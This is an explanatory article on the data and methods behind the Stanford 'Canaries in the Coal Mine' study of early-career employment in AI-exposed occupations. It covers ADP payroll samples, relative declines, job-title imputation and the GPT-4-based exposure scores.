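# How the Stanford study measured a 13% fall in entry-level employment: data and methods

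## The study and its three headline figures

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* examines employment in the United States since generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, came into wide use. Three Stanford University economists wrote it. Erik Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and was among the first researchers to measure what information technology adds to productivity. Bharat Chandar is a labor economist, and Ruyu Chen studies how firms adopt new technology. The title refers to the birds that miners once carried underground because gas overcame them before it overcame people. The economists suggest that workers at the start of their careers might similarly feel the effects of AI before everyone else.

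In August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, which reported a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Exposure is an estimate of how far AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone in that occupation uses it. The study uses employees aged 22 to 25 as a proxy for entry-level workers and calls them early-career workers.

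In slides for a January 2026 conference, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked whether changes driven by AI are already visible in the labor market, particularly for entry-level workers. The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate and the usual source for such questions, is too small for this purpose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that since 2021 it has reached between 44,000 and 51,000 employed people of all ages each month. If one in ten were 22 to 25, dividing those roughly 5,000 people into five groups by AI exposure would leave about 1,000 in each. In a group that size, a change of several percent can result purely from which households happened to be surveyed. Chandar had run into this limit in an earlier paper using the same survey, where he found little overall difference between more and less exposed occupations but could not measure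 young workers well.

ADP, the largest payroll processor in the country, gave the Stanford researchers access to monthly payroll records. The main sample included between 250,000 and 350,000 early-career workers. The records arrive quickly, which matters when generative AI changes from month to month. Job postings and online career profiles are also quick and detailed, but they depend on what firms and people choose to publish, and generative AI may lead employers to post openings they have little intention of filling.

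ADP belongs to the lab's corporate affiliate program and has the right to review the paper, but only to keep confidential information out of it. Outside economists cannot download the underlying records, so they cannot rerun the analysis, though the lab publishes occupation-level results every month.

### What a relative decline is

All three of the study's headline figures are relative declines, which means they are measured against a comparison group. A relative decline can occur even when the number of jobs does not fall.

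In November 2022, a hypothetical town has 1,000 young workers in exposed occupations and 1,000 in less exposed ones. Three years later, exposed employment has fallen 1% to 990, while less exposed employment has grown to 1,100. If exposed employment had grown at the same rate, it would also have reached 1,100. It is 10% below that level, so the relative decline is 10%, nearly all of it due to growth in the less exposed group. If exposed employment had instead risen to 1,045, there would still have been a relative decline of 5%.

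Some press coverage missed this distinction on the first day. The Los Angeles Times' *AI makes it harder for entry-level coders to find jobs, study says* (2025) described the 13% as an absolute drop in employment over three years, whereas Fortune (2025) kept the word "relative". The absolute drop was much smaller. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted 6% fewer early-career workers in July 2025 than in late 2022 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI.

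### Three versions

The authors have released the study three times, each time with newer data and a new headline.

| Released | Last month of data | Headline relative decline | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Regression with firm controls |
| November 13, 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Regression with firm controls |
| August 12, 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Simple comparison of growth |

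The 13% and 16% figures come from the same regression method, which compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth inside the same firms. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) rightly presents them as a growing gap. The 19% figure does not belong in that series because it comes from a simple comparison of the two most exposed fifths with the other three across the whole sample, without any adjustment.

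*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that, by the simple comparison, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. The gap therefore grew by four percentage points in eleven months. The two headline figures suggest a rise of six points, but they use different measures.

The regression estimate, however, shrank. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the original sample rules to the June 2026 data, after improving how they match job titles to occupations, the estimate for the most exposed fifth was only about 5%. They say they changed the headline figure because the simple comparison requires no modeling choices. That is a fair reason, but the change also moved the emphasis away from a result that had become weaker. They disclose the regression's sensitivity in their public summary and give the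 numbers in an appendix.

The 13% figure dates from August 2025 and uses data that end in July 2025. People often date it to August 2026, probably because the study's web page now offers the August 2026 revision under the original title, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues send out earlier versions only on request. The revision's introduction also mentions the 13% as a past headline figure, which readers who skim can easily mistake for a current one.

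Other sources also get the dates wrong or make an invalid comparison. A careers post from Amherst College's Loeb Center, *AI is having ‘a significant and disproportionate’ effect* (2026), gives the 13% as a drop between 2022 and 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘It’s not going away’*, has the original data running to August 2025, the month the study was released. In late August 2026, Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) repeated an Ars Technica report that compared the new 19% with "just 13 percent" the year before. The change of measure makes that comparison invalid.

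### The three comparisons

A fall in young workers' employment would not by itself be strong evidence about AI's effect, because firms hire fewer beginners for many reasons. The study has to deal with confounders, which are factors other than AI that tend to accompany AI exposure and also affect employment, so their effects can be mistaken for AI's. It relies on three comparisons, each meant to rule out a different group of confounders.

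Comparing more exposed with less exposed occupations controls for anything that affects all young workers equally. Early-career employment in the payroll sample was about 2% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022, while employment in every older age group had grown. A weaker job market for all beginners could produce that pattern, but it should affect nursing aides as well as software developers. In the 2025 data, employment of young health aides grew faster than that of older ones, while employment of young developers and young customer service agents fell.

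Comparing young with older workers in the same occupations controls for anything that affects an occupation as a whole. If companies wanted less software, for example, employment should fall among experienced developers as well as new ones. In the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of workers aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% between November 2022 and June 2026. They treat experienced workers as a placebo group, one that goes through nearly all the same events but that AI should so far have affected little. That expectation is itself a hypothesis. They suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is mostly what beginners have to offer, more readily than the know-how that comes with practice.

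The placebo is imperfect because a hiring freeze unrelated to AI could also open a gap between exposed and less exposed young workers while leaving older ones untouched. When firms stop hiring, a 40-year-old developer keeps her job and stays in her age group, but the 22-to-25 group constantly loses people who turn 26 and needs new hires to hold its size. Exposed occupations also require a degree more often, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. The authors respond that they see a similar gap in occupations that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where hiring patterns are more alike across exposure levels. This helps, though the 18-to-21 sample is small and its numbers vary a lot.

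Developers and nursing aides differed in pay, schooling and much else long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. To account for lasting differences between occupations, the authors compare employment before and after the release. They set each group's employment to 1 at the starting month (October 2022 in the 2025 versions, November 2022 in the latest) and follow only the change from there, which removes constant differences in size.

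This comparison does not remove the effects of other things that changed at about the same time. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and technology firms pulled back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. The comparison also does not account for a gap that was already widening before ChatGPT. The release date is a rough marker, since few employers could have reorganized their hiring around a chatbot within weeks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report in the February 2026 note on timing that, with firm controls, the decline becomes notable only in 2024, and that the earlier declines were probably at least partly due to other causes.

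Given these comparisons, any explanation has to involve something that hit young workers harder than older ones, more so in exposed occupations than in others, and mostly after 2022. AI fits. Remote work might also fit, if it makes beginners harder to train, and so might the pandemic's damage to schooling, if it affected the graduates whom exposed occupations recruit.

Researchers control for confounders like these, meaning they adjust an estimate so that it compares only cases that are alike in those respects. The 13% figure controls for the firm. It compares more and less exposed young workers at the same employer in the same month, so a bad month that affects the whole firm equally cannot create a gap between them.

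### Chance and cause

Even with a perfect comparison, the estimate varies somewhat from one random sample to the next. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. Researchers usually call an estimate statistically significant if chance alone would produce one so far from zero less than one time in twenty. Such an estimate is about two standard errors or more from zero.

In one regression from the 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that early-career employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The standard error is 3.6, so the plausible range runs from about 11 to 25 points. For workers aged 50 and over, the same regression gives a fall of 0.9 points with a standard error of 2.9, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

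Statistical significance does not establish cause, because a confounder can also produce a large, precise and significant estimate. A small standard error also does not mean that ADP's clients are typical of American employers.

### What the authors claim

The authors' wording has grown more careful from version to version. In the abstract of August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported early evidence "consistent with the hypothesis" that the "AI revolution" was beginning to have "a significant and disproportionate impact" on entry-level workers, and they called the results robust to alternative explanations. This is not quite a causal claim, and they warned in the body of the paper that factors other than generative AI might play a part. But the abstract's wording encouraged a causal reading, and Mousicos (2025), in *AI Has Caused Entry-Level Employment to Drop, Says Study*, presented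 the 13% as the result of AI in the workplace.

By November, the phrase "AI revolution" no longer appeared in the abstract. Brynjolfsson and colleagues begin the August 2026 abstract by saying they see no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy. They then describe their facts as "early, descriptive indicators" rather than causal estimates. A descriptive result shows that two things moved together, while a causal estimate would show how many of these young people would have had jobs without generative AI.

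The abstract now also lists findings that complicate the AI explanation: the gap shrinks when the authors control for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. But all three versions include a nearly identical sentence saying that the results fit the idea that generative AI has started to affect entry-level employment.

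In their summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is causing the changes. One reason is that nobody can observe the same economy without AI. Another is that the payroll records identify firms only by anonymous codes, so the researchers cannot match them to outside information on which employers have adopted AI. They know each worker's job but have to rely on estimates of how much of it AI could do.

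## The payroll records and how the sample was built

ADP runs payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million people in the United States. That is one in six American workers according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), or roughly a fifth of the private-sector workforce according to the Pew Research Center. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' ADP sample includes only the records that meet all their conditions, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month.

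### From 26 million workers to 5 million

Each month's sample includes only full-time workers under 70 with positive earnings. The full-time rule excludes many of the jobs that young people hold in shops and restaurants. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues also included part-time and temporary workers, they found a similar pattern by age and exposure.

The researchers also require her employer to have earnings records in every month from January 2021 to the end of the data. This excludes a firm that became an ADP client in March 2021, or one that closed or changed payroll provider in 2024. Economists call a sample built this way a balanced panel.

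Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not report how many workers each rule removed. ADP has no job title for about 30% of workers, but dropping all of them would still leave some 18 million. Most of the reduction must therefore come from the other conditions, probably mainly the requirement for an unbroken record of several years.

Because the panel has to reach the latest month, its membership changes with each release. A firm that left ADP in early 2026 could contribute to the 13% figure of August 2025 but is absent from the 2026 revision, including its records for 2021 to 2025. The sample rules differed in a few other ways as well:

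| | August 2025 version | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Records in every month, January 2021 to July 2025 | Records in every month, January 2021 to June 2026 |
| Ages | 18 to 70 | Under 70 |
| Workers without a job title | Dropped | Occupation filled in from the worker's own history where possible |
| Workers per month | 3.5 to 5 million | 3.5 to 5 million |

The main panel starts in January 2021, in the middle of the pandemic, and covers only 22 months before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If exposed occupations were doing unusually well or badly in 2021, the panel has no normal year to compare them with. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore built a second balanced panel that starts in January 2018. The three extra years, two of them before the pandemic, let them check whether the groups were already diverging.

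The longer panel is a smaller sample because fewer firms have stayed with ADP for eight and a half years. In 2025 the Stanford economists used it only as a check and noted that it made the data somewhat noisier. In the 2026 revision they made it the main sample for comparing employment changes across occupations. It gives the estimate of a 17.9-point relative decline for the most exposed fifth. The same calculation on firms present since 2021 gives 19.3 points, so the choice of panel makes little difference to that result.

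### From job titles to occupations

Payroll records list job titles, but researchers score AI exposure by occupation. ADP uses more than 7,000 standardized titles, such as "Plant documentation control specialist" and "Enterprise content management manager". Its research team assigns each title a code from the Standard Occupational Classification, the federal government's list of occupations, also using job descriptions, industry and location.

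ADP uses the 2010 edition of the list and the exposure scores use the 2018 edition, so the Stanford researchers translate the codes before attaching the scores. The lab's public version of the data has just over 730 occupations, or about ten titles for each. The codes are estimates, and an error at this stage can put a worker in the wrong exposure group. For the 2026 revision, the researchers improved the translation between ADP's codes and the outside data.

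The larger problem is that 30% of workers have no job title. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and colleagues dropped them, which can create false changes in employment unless titles are missing at random. Suppose a developer starts work in March 2022, but her employer first enters her title in May 2023. If researchers drop records without titles, she first appears in the data in May 2023, as if she had just been hired. If her title is later removed, the data show a lost job even though she still works there.

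The share of workers without an occupation code jumped in September and October 2025. The second version of the study, whose headline figure was 16%, used data through September 2025, so its data include the first month of the jump.

For the 2026 revision, the researchers fill the gaps from each worker's own history. They carry forward the most recent code or, if there is no earlier code, carry the next one back. The developer above would count as a developer from March 2022 on, even if her title later went missing. They still exclude workers who never have a code. Filling the gaps shrinks the spike of autumn 2025, but it assumes that people did the same job in the months without a title, which will be wrong for some who changed roles.

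The size of the decline depends on the filling rule. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report June 2026 employment as a share of its November 2022 level for early-career workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The share is 0.92 with no filling, 0.93 with forward filling alone, and 0.88 with filling in both directions, which is the main version.

The study concludes that the filling rule does not drive its findings. This is true of the direction of the result: in all three versions, employment of young workers falls in the most exposed occupations and grows in the least exposed, and older workers show no comparable split. But the size of the fall depends on the rule. The main version has the steepest fall, 12%, which is one and a half times the 8% fall in another version.

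The two kinds of filling probably shift the result in opposite directions because one uses later records and the other uses earlier ones. Backward filling can add a worker to the November 2022 count using a title her employer entered at any time in the following three and a half years. It cannot add anyone to the count for the final month, June 2026, because no later records exist yet. It therefore raises the starting count more than the final one, which makes the measured change more negative. Forward filling has the opposite bias because the researchers have a longer history to draw on for June 2026 than for November 2022.

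Neither method can recover recent hires without a title at the end of the period, and young workers are more likely than others to be recent hires. This distortion should affect exposed and less exposed occupations alike, and if so, much of it cancels out when the researchers compare the two. It would not cancel out if employers took longer to enter titles for new staff in exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove job titles are missing at random. They found that the trend in missing codes differs little by age but more by sector. The result for age is reassuring, because a fault that affects all ages equally should not produce a decline among the young alone. The differences by sector are less reassuring, because exposed and less exposed occupations cluster in different sectors.

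### What a balanced panel gains and distorts

The sample follows a fixed set of firms so that clients joining or leaving ADP aren't mistaken for changes in the labor market. Otherwise, if a bank with 3,000 tellers moved its payroll from ADP to a competitor, 3,000 jobs in an exposed occupation would disappear from the data even though every teller was still employed.

A balanced panel also removes real changes in employment, because it excludes companies founded after the start date and those that failed before the end date. If two firms have 100 workers each, and one grows to 110 while the other closes, a balanced panel shows 10% growth, although total employment has fallen by 45%.

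Between November 2022 and June 2026, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, employment in the balanced panel grew by 6.3%. Official nonfarm payrolls, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of jobs across the economy, grew by 3.1%. The researchers suggest that the panel may have grown faster because it includes only surviving firms. They also cite earlier research that found employers using ADP tend to grow faster than the typical American employer, which may contribute to the difference.

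In the unbalanced sample, which includes firms that enter and leave, employment fell by 3.7%. The country gained jobs over the same period, so this fall probably reflects which firms were in ADP's records more than it reflects the labor market. The unbalanced series also varies more from month to month. Neither sample is a good guide to total employment, and the official figure lies between them.

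The gap between exposed and less exposed young workers, which matters more than the totals for the study's main question, does not appear to depend on the choice of sample. In both the 2025 and 2026 versions, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison by age and exposure on the unbalanced sample and found similar patterns. Because overall growth differs so much between the two samples, this is good evidence that the selection of surviving firms did not create the gap.

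The unbalanced sample still contains only ADP clients. If young people who would once have joined a large company now start at small new firms that do not use ADP, the data will show a decline in entry-level jobs even though the jobs have only moved. ADP's records cannot show whether this has happened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise the possibility and note that applications to start new businesses have run well above their pre-pandemic level. They also cite early evidence that startups built around AI have smaller and more senior staffs than other startups, which would make them unlikely to hire many beginners.

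### Whom the sample represents

Large employers dominate the sample. Very few of its firms have fewer than ten employees, although businesses of that size are common in the Census Bureau's count of American firms. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes monthly updates from a similar balanced panel. When that series launched, the panel comprised 25,000 firms with 4.6 million workers in November 2022, or about 184 per firm, not counting those whose occupation is unknown.

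Manufacturing accounts for 23.3% of the sample's records and professional and business services for 20.5%. Retail accounts for only 5.9%, and leisure and hospitality for 3.9%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that, compared with the Census Bureau's figures, the sample has too much manufacturing and wholesale trade and too little retail, hotels and restaurants. Excluding part-time workers probably adds to the underrepresentation of retail and restaurants.

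The authors also found that the sample has a larger share of workers in occupations with high AI exposure than two national household surveys do, among both women and men. In the lab's panel, the most exposed fifth of occupations accounted for 38.3% of workers in November 2022, and the least exposed fifth accounted for 6.4%. The shares differ partly because each fifth contains the same number of occupations, regardless of how many people work in them. The least exposed fifth, which served as the baseline for the 13% figure, thus had about 294,000 workers of all ages in a panel of 4.6 million.

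The study compares growth within each group, not the groups' sizes, so having too many exposed workers in the sample does not by itself produce a gap. It does affect results that pool all occupations. The 2% fall in early-career employment, for example, would have been smaller if the sample had fewer workers in the shrinking occupations and more in the growing ones. The sample also has too few small firms, so the study's estimates will be too high for the country as a whole if large companies have cut back on beginners in exposed jobs more than small ones have. National surveys show a smaller gap, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously.

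ADP Research adjusts for such differences in its own monthly jobs report by aligning its estimates each year with the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, a nearly complete count based on the tax records that businesses file for unemployment insurance. The Stanford sample has no comparable adjustment. The lab warns that the sample does not represent the American labor market or all of ADP's clients, and plans to expand and reweight it in future.

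### Funding and access

ADP supplied the records, belongs to the lab's affiliate program, and sponsors another research project there, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe as unrelated to the paper. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has worked on making ADP's jobs report faster and more accurate, according to its *National Employment Report (ADP)* project page. A note accompanying Brynjolfsson's *How representative is ADP employment data?* lists him and Nela Richardson, ADP's chief economist, as contributors to the jobs report. Brynjolfsson, the study's lead author, therefore works closely with the company whose data he is assessing.

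Under the stated terms, ADP has a right of review but no say over the findings. The company did promote them in the week of the first release, when Richardson presented the study in a column titled *Yes, AI is affecting employment. Here's the data*. The title made a stronger claim than the study's own wording. In October 2025, ADP corrected the column's employment figures for customer service workers.

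Outsiders can ask the researchers for the code. With it and the occupation-level results the lab publishes, they can check how the researchers applied their rules and whether the published series support the conclusions drawn from them. The monthly updates will not match the paper exactly because they use a five-year window that moves forward with each release, which changes the set of firms covered.

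The code is of limited use without the payroll records, which ADP provides under an agreement that bars their publication. Outside economists cannot change the full-time rule, fill in missing job titles differently or check how ADP assigned titles to occupations. They also cannot measure how much each change in the data processing contributed to the fall in the regression estimate between the 2025 and 2026 versions.

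## How occupations were scored for exposure to AI

The Stanford economists ranked the occupations in ADP's records by AI exposure, using an existing score from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *GPTs are GPTs*, estimated how much of the work in each American occupation a large language model could speed up. Large language models are the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and they produce text and code. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *Science* published a short version in 2024.

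### Rating the tasks

The scores start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations into tasks. Release 27.2, which Eloundou and colleagues used, has 19,265 tasks for 1,016 occupations, or about 19 each. One task for online merchants is e-mailing customers to confirm a purchase and its shipment.

For each task, a rater judged whether a language model could cut the time a worker needs by at least half without lowering the quality. Under the instructions, the worker has average skill, a laptop and OpenAI's best model of the time. That model could handle about 2,000 words of text and knew nothing about the past year unless the user supplied it. The rater then chose a label:

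- E0, no exposure: the model would not halve the time, or would make the result worse. Tasks that need hands or a lot of personal contact belong here.
- E1, direct exposure: the model alone, through a chat window, would halve the time. Examples are translating, summarizing a medium-length document and writing code.
- E2, exposure with added software: the model alone would not be enough, but a program built on top of it could halve the time. Such a program might search a company's files or suggest replies to a customer service agent during a call.

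Raters marked tasks that would need image tools separately, and Eloundou and colleagues then merged these into E2.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it partly because raters could apply it easily. Under this threshold, a task that AI shortens by 40% counts as unexposed, and a task that AI shortens by half counts the same as one AI does almost entirely.

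Labeling a task E2 also takes a lot of imagination. The instructions list negotiating a contract as E2 because each side could describe its position and a model could then resolve the dispute, although many people would first have to accept the new tool. They also list prescribing allergy medicine, even though a doctor would still have to make the decision.

### How well people and GPT-4 agreed

Eloundou and colleagues collected two sets of ratings, one from people and one from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The researchers rated the clearly physical activities themselves and hired people experienced in judging OpenAI's models to rate most of the rest. The hired raters knew the technology well but did not come from a wide range of occupations. GPT-4 labeled every task using similar instructions, which the researchers had reworded to bring its answers closer to a sample of human labels.

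The Stanford study uses the GPT-4 ratings. Eloundou and colleagues treat the human ratings as their main results, though they regard neither set as the truth.

People and GPT-4 agreed moderately well, choosing the same label 65.6% of the time. They would have matched about 39% of the time if each had assigned labels at random, using E0, E1 and E2 as often as they actually did.

Agreement between the two sets, relative to chance, was much better on some questions than on others. They matched 82.1% of the time on whether AI could help with a task at all, with or without added software, against about 50% by chance. They matched 80.8% of the time on whether a chatbot alone would be enough, but random labeling would have produced a match about 75% of the time, because only about 15% of tasks were in that category in both sets. The correlation between the two sets on this question was only 0.22,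 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

GPT-4's answers also depended on the wording of the instructions. With slightly different wording, it gave the same label 76% of the time, and the average score across occupations fell from 0.33 to 0.26.

Much of this disagreement cancels out when the tasks are averaged into occupations, and Eloundou and colleagues found that people and GPT-4 largely agreed at that level. But their lists of the five most exposed occupations had none in common. GPT-4's list included mathematicians, blockchain engineers and proofreaders, while the human list included survey researchers, writers and interpreters. This difference probably matters little for the Stanford study, which only sorts occupations into fifths by exposure.

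### The formula for beta

The score that the Stanford economists use is called beta:

β = share of tasks labeled E1 + 0.5 × share of tasks labeled E2

Tasks that need added software count half because someone has to invest in building and installing it. O*NET divides tasks into core and supplemental, and core tasks count twice as much as supplemental ones in the shares.

Estimates of exposure depend heavily on whether they count software built on language models. The 2024 *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs* estimates that 1.8% of jobs have more than half their tasks affected by language models with simple interfaces. The share rises to just over 46% when existing and likely future software is included. Beta is a compromise between these two ways of counting.

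Take an invented occupation, the permit clerk in a town hall, with four core tasks and two supplemental ones:

| Task | Type | Label | Weight | Contribution to beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to applicants | Core | E1 | 20% | 0.20 |
| Check applications against current building rules | Core | E2 | 20% | 0.10 |
| Search the archive for earlier permits | Core | E2 | 20% | 0.10 |
| Help applicants in person at the counter | Core | E0 | 20% | 0 |
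| Summarize residents' comments | Supplemental | E1 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Post notices at building sites | Supplemental | E0 | 10% | 0 |

The E1 tasks have a combined weight of 30% and the E2 tasks 40%, so beta is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.50. Across 750 real occupations, Eloundou and colleagues found a median GPT-4 score of 0.34, and a quarter of the occupations scored 0.50 or more. The permit clerk would therefore fall in the second-highest fifth. If GPT-4 had labeled checking the applications as something a chatbot could do alone, the score would rise to 0.60, probably enough for the top fifth. Most real occupations have more tasks, so a single label affects their scores less.

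An occupation in which every task was E2 would have a beta of 0.50, even though a chatbot alone would not halve the time any of them takes, so a score of 0.50 does not mean that AI could do half the job. The formula also does not account for how many hours each task takes. Eloundou and colleagues mention that barbers have fairly high exposure when the importance of tasks is left out, presumably because a barber's paperwork then counts as much as cutting hair.

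### From scores to five groups of workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched the scores to ADP's older occupation codes in two steps. They first dropped the two digits that O*NET adds to the six-digit federal codes for finer distinctions, which grouped acute care nurses and critical care nurses with other registered nurses. They then used a Bureau of Labor Statistics conversion table, or crosswalk, to go from 2018 codes to 2010 codes. Some occupations do not match one to one. For example, the 2018 edition combines applications and systems software developers, who have separate codes in the 2010 edition.

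After the conversion, the researchers ranked the occupations by beta and divided them into five exposure quintiles, from 1 (least exposed) to 5 (most exposed). The results show that the quintiles contain equal numbers of occupations, not workers, though the researchers do not say this explicitly. If the quintiles contained equal numbers of workers, quintiles 4 and 5 together would hold 40% of the sample. In 2022 they held between 51% and 74% of both men and women in every age group from 22 up.

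Once the boundaries are set, the researchers add up the workers in each quintile, so the large occupations dominate the employment trends. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list the largest occupations in each quintile as of October 2022, including these:

| Exposure quintile | Typical occupations |
|---|---|
| 1 (least exposed) | Freight and stock movers, housekeeping cleaners, forklift operators, home health aides, plumbers |
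| 2 | General repair workers, nursing assistants, restaurant cooks, security guards, electricians |
| 3 | Registered nurses, retail salespeople, heavy truck drivers, medical assistants, schoolteachers |
| 4 | Sales managers, lawyers, financial analysts, graphic designers |
| 5 (most exposed) | Customer service representatives, accountants, software developers, receptionists, bank tellers |

Most of these placements are plausible, but some of the occupation sizes are surprising. Chief executives are the largest occupation in quintile 5, ahead of customer service representatives, and taxi drivers and chauffeurs outnumber registered nurses in quintile 3. Nationally, customer service representatives and nurses are both far more numerous than the occupations ranked above them here. This could be because ADP's clients are not typical employers, but more likely some job titles were assigned the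 wrong occupation code.

Occupations near a quintile boundary can also change groups. First-line production supervisors were in quintile 3 in the November 2025 version by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In the August 2026 revision, they are in quintile 4 in the list of occupations but still in quintile 3 in a chart caption. The improved crosswalk may have moved them, and the caption may not have been updated.

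### What the score cannot show

Like any estimate of exposure, beta measures potential rather than actual use. It also does not distinguish between AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them. If software lets a bookkeeper handle twice as many accounts, her firm might need fewer bookkeepers, or it might lower its prices and attract enough new business to hire more. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately left this question open. For evidence of actual use, the Stanford economists draw on a separate set of scores based on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

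The ratings also date from 2023, when ChatGPT ran on models of the GPT-3.5 generation. Raters had to assume limits, such as 2,000 words of text, that no longer apply. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one software engineering benchmark on which AI systems solved 4.4% of problems in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. The task descriptions are becoming dated too, since O*NET is now on release 30.3.

An old score has the advantage that nobody could have adjusted it to fit what happened to employment afterwards. Progress in AI doesn't affect the quintiles, which depend only on the ranking, if it raises every occupation's exposure by a similar amount. But if AI has since become much more useful in occupations that ranked in the middle in 2023, the comparison group includes workers who are now highly exposed, and the measured gap could understate the difference that AI makes.

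A more serious difficulty is that beta closely follows education, pay and desk work. In the data of Eloundou and colleagues, occupations that require no formal credential have a median income of $31,900 and an average GPT-4 score of 0.10, compared with $78,375 and 0.51 for those that typically require a bachelor's degree. Rock told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that language models were much more likely to affect knowledge workers such as lawyers and analysts. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, only two of the occupations that people can do from home are in quintile 1.

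It is reasonable for office jobs to score high, because language models work with text, and people who work with text mostly sit at desks and often have degrees. But comparing the most exposed quintile with the least exposed therefore largely means comparing office work with manual, cleaning and care work. Anything else that has reduced the hiring of young office workers since 2022 would also show up as an effect of exposure.

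### Five other measures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other exposure measures to check whether their findings depended on beta. The oldest, from 2018, rates how suitable work activities are for machine learning, the broader set of techniques that includes language models. Three come from Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, who estimated how far AI can supply the abilities each occupation requires. They published a general index in 2021 and variants for language models and image generation in 2023. The last is a 2025 score from Microsoft researchers, who examined conversations with the company's Bing Copilot chatbot to see which kinds of work AI can help with.

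Under all five exposure measures, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by between 10% and 13% in the most exposed quintile from November 2022 to June 2026, while it grew in the least exposed quintiles. Under the beta measure, the fall was 12%. These are absolute falls, whereas the 13% headline figure is a relative one, so the match is a coincidence.

The agreement makes it unlikely that the result came from a quirk of beta, such as GPT-4's labels, the 50% threshold or the half weight for added software. If it had, it should have weakened or disappeared under measures that have none of these features. The Felten measures differ further from beta because they do not start from tasks.

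Using several exposure measures is of limited help in separating the effect of AI from other causes of a decline in office work, because the measures overlap. Eloundou and colleagues found that pay and a group of earlier technology measures, including suitability for machine learning and a 2018 forerunner of the Felten index, together accounted for 69% of the variation in GPT-4's scores across occupations. Brynjolfsson and Rock helped create the machine learning measure, and Eloundou, Rock and their co-authors modeled their own approach on it. The Copilot score is more independent because it draws on real use, but people who use a chatbot for work also tend to have desk jobs. If firms cut back on young office workers for any reason, employment in exposed occupations will appear to fall under every measure that ranks accountants above roofers.

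Two of the results raise some doubt about what the measures capture. The machine learning measure is four years older than ChatGPT, and the image-generation measure covers a technology that has little to do with customer service or accounting, yet both show about the same fall as the measures designed for language models. They may happen to rank the right occupations highly. But the similarity would also make sense if the decline had more to do with office work in general than with any particular ability of AI.

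A sharper test would focus on the occupations where the measures disagree. If young workers' employment fell in jobs with high exposure to language models but low exposure to image generation, and held steady in jobs with the opposite pattern, a general decline in office hiring would be a much less plausible explanation.

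## Who counts as entry-level, and what was counted

Brynjolfsson and colleagues define entry-level workers by age alone. They count anyone aged 22 to 25 as an early-career worker, whatever their job title, rank in the firm or years of experience. They divide older workers into five groups (26 to 30, 31 to 34, 35 to 40, 41 to 49, and 50 and over) and estimate the change in employment separately for each of the six groups.

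At 22, most Americans who went straight from school to a four-year degree have just finished it, but many other 22-year-olds have been working since 18. An appendix chart covers full-time workers aged 18 to 21. The researchers label that group "Entry" and workers aged 22 to 25 "Early Career 1".

### Working out ages

For privacy reasons, the researchers see each worker's year of birth but not the date. They fill in a birth month using figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on how American births are spread over the year.

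In June 2026, people born from 2001 to 2003 must be between 22 and 25. Someone born in 2000 could be 25 or 26, and someone born in 2004 could be 21 or 22. If the researchers draw a birth month at random for each of these people, about one in eight of the workers they count as 22 to 25 will really be up to six months too old or too young. The error is largest in midsummer and small around New Year. It should affect exposed and less exposed occupations alike, so it is unlikely to create a gap between them.

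Early-career workers make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, but they outnumber the employed people of all ages in the monthly Current Population Survey several times over. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the ADP data include earnings for all of these young workers, while the survey records earnings for only 10,000 to 12,000 people a month. The difference is greater for single occupations. In a typical month the survey reaches between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, so adding or losing five would change the estimate by at least 10%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that survey estimates for such groups often change by 20% or more from month to month.

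### How well age stands in for experience

The age rule misses some beginners. The study counts a teacher who takes her first programming job at 34 among the experienced developers it compares with young ones. Law school takes three years after college, so new lawyers are rarely younger than 25, and most are too old for the early-career group almost as soon as they start. The main sample also leaves out beginners who work part-time.

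The rule also includes people who are not beginners. A 25-year-old electrician who started at 18 has seven years of experience.

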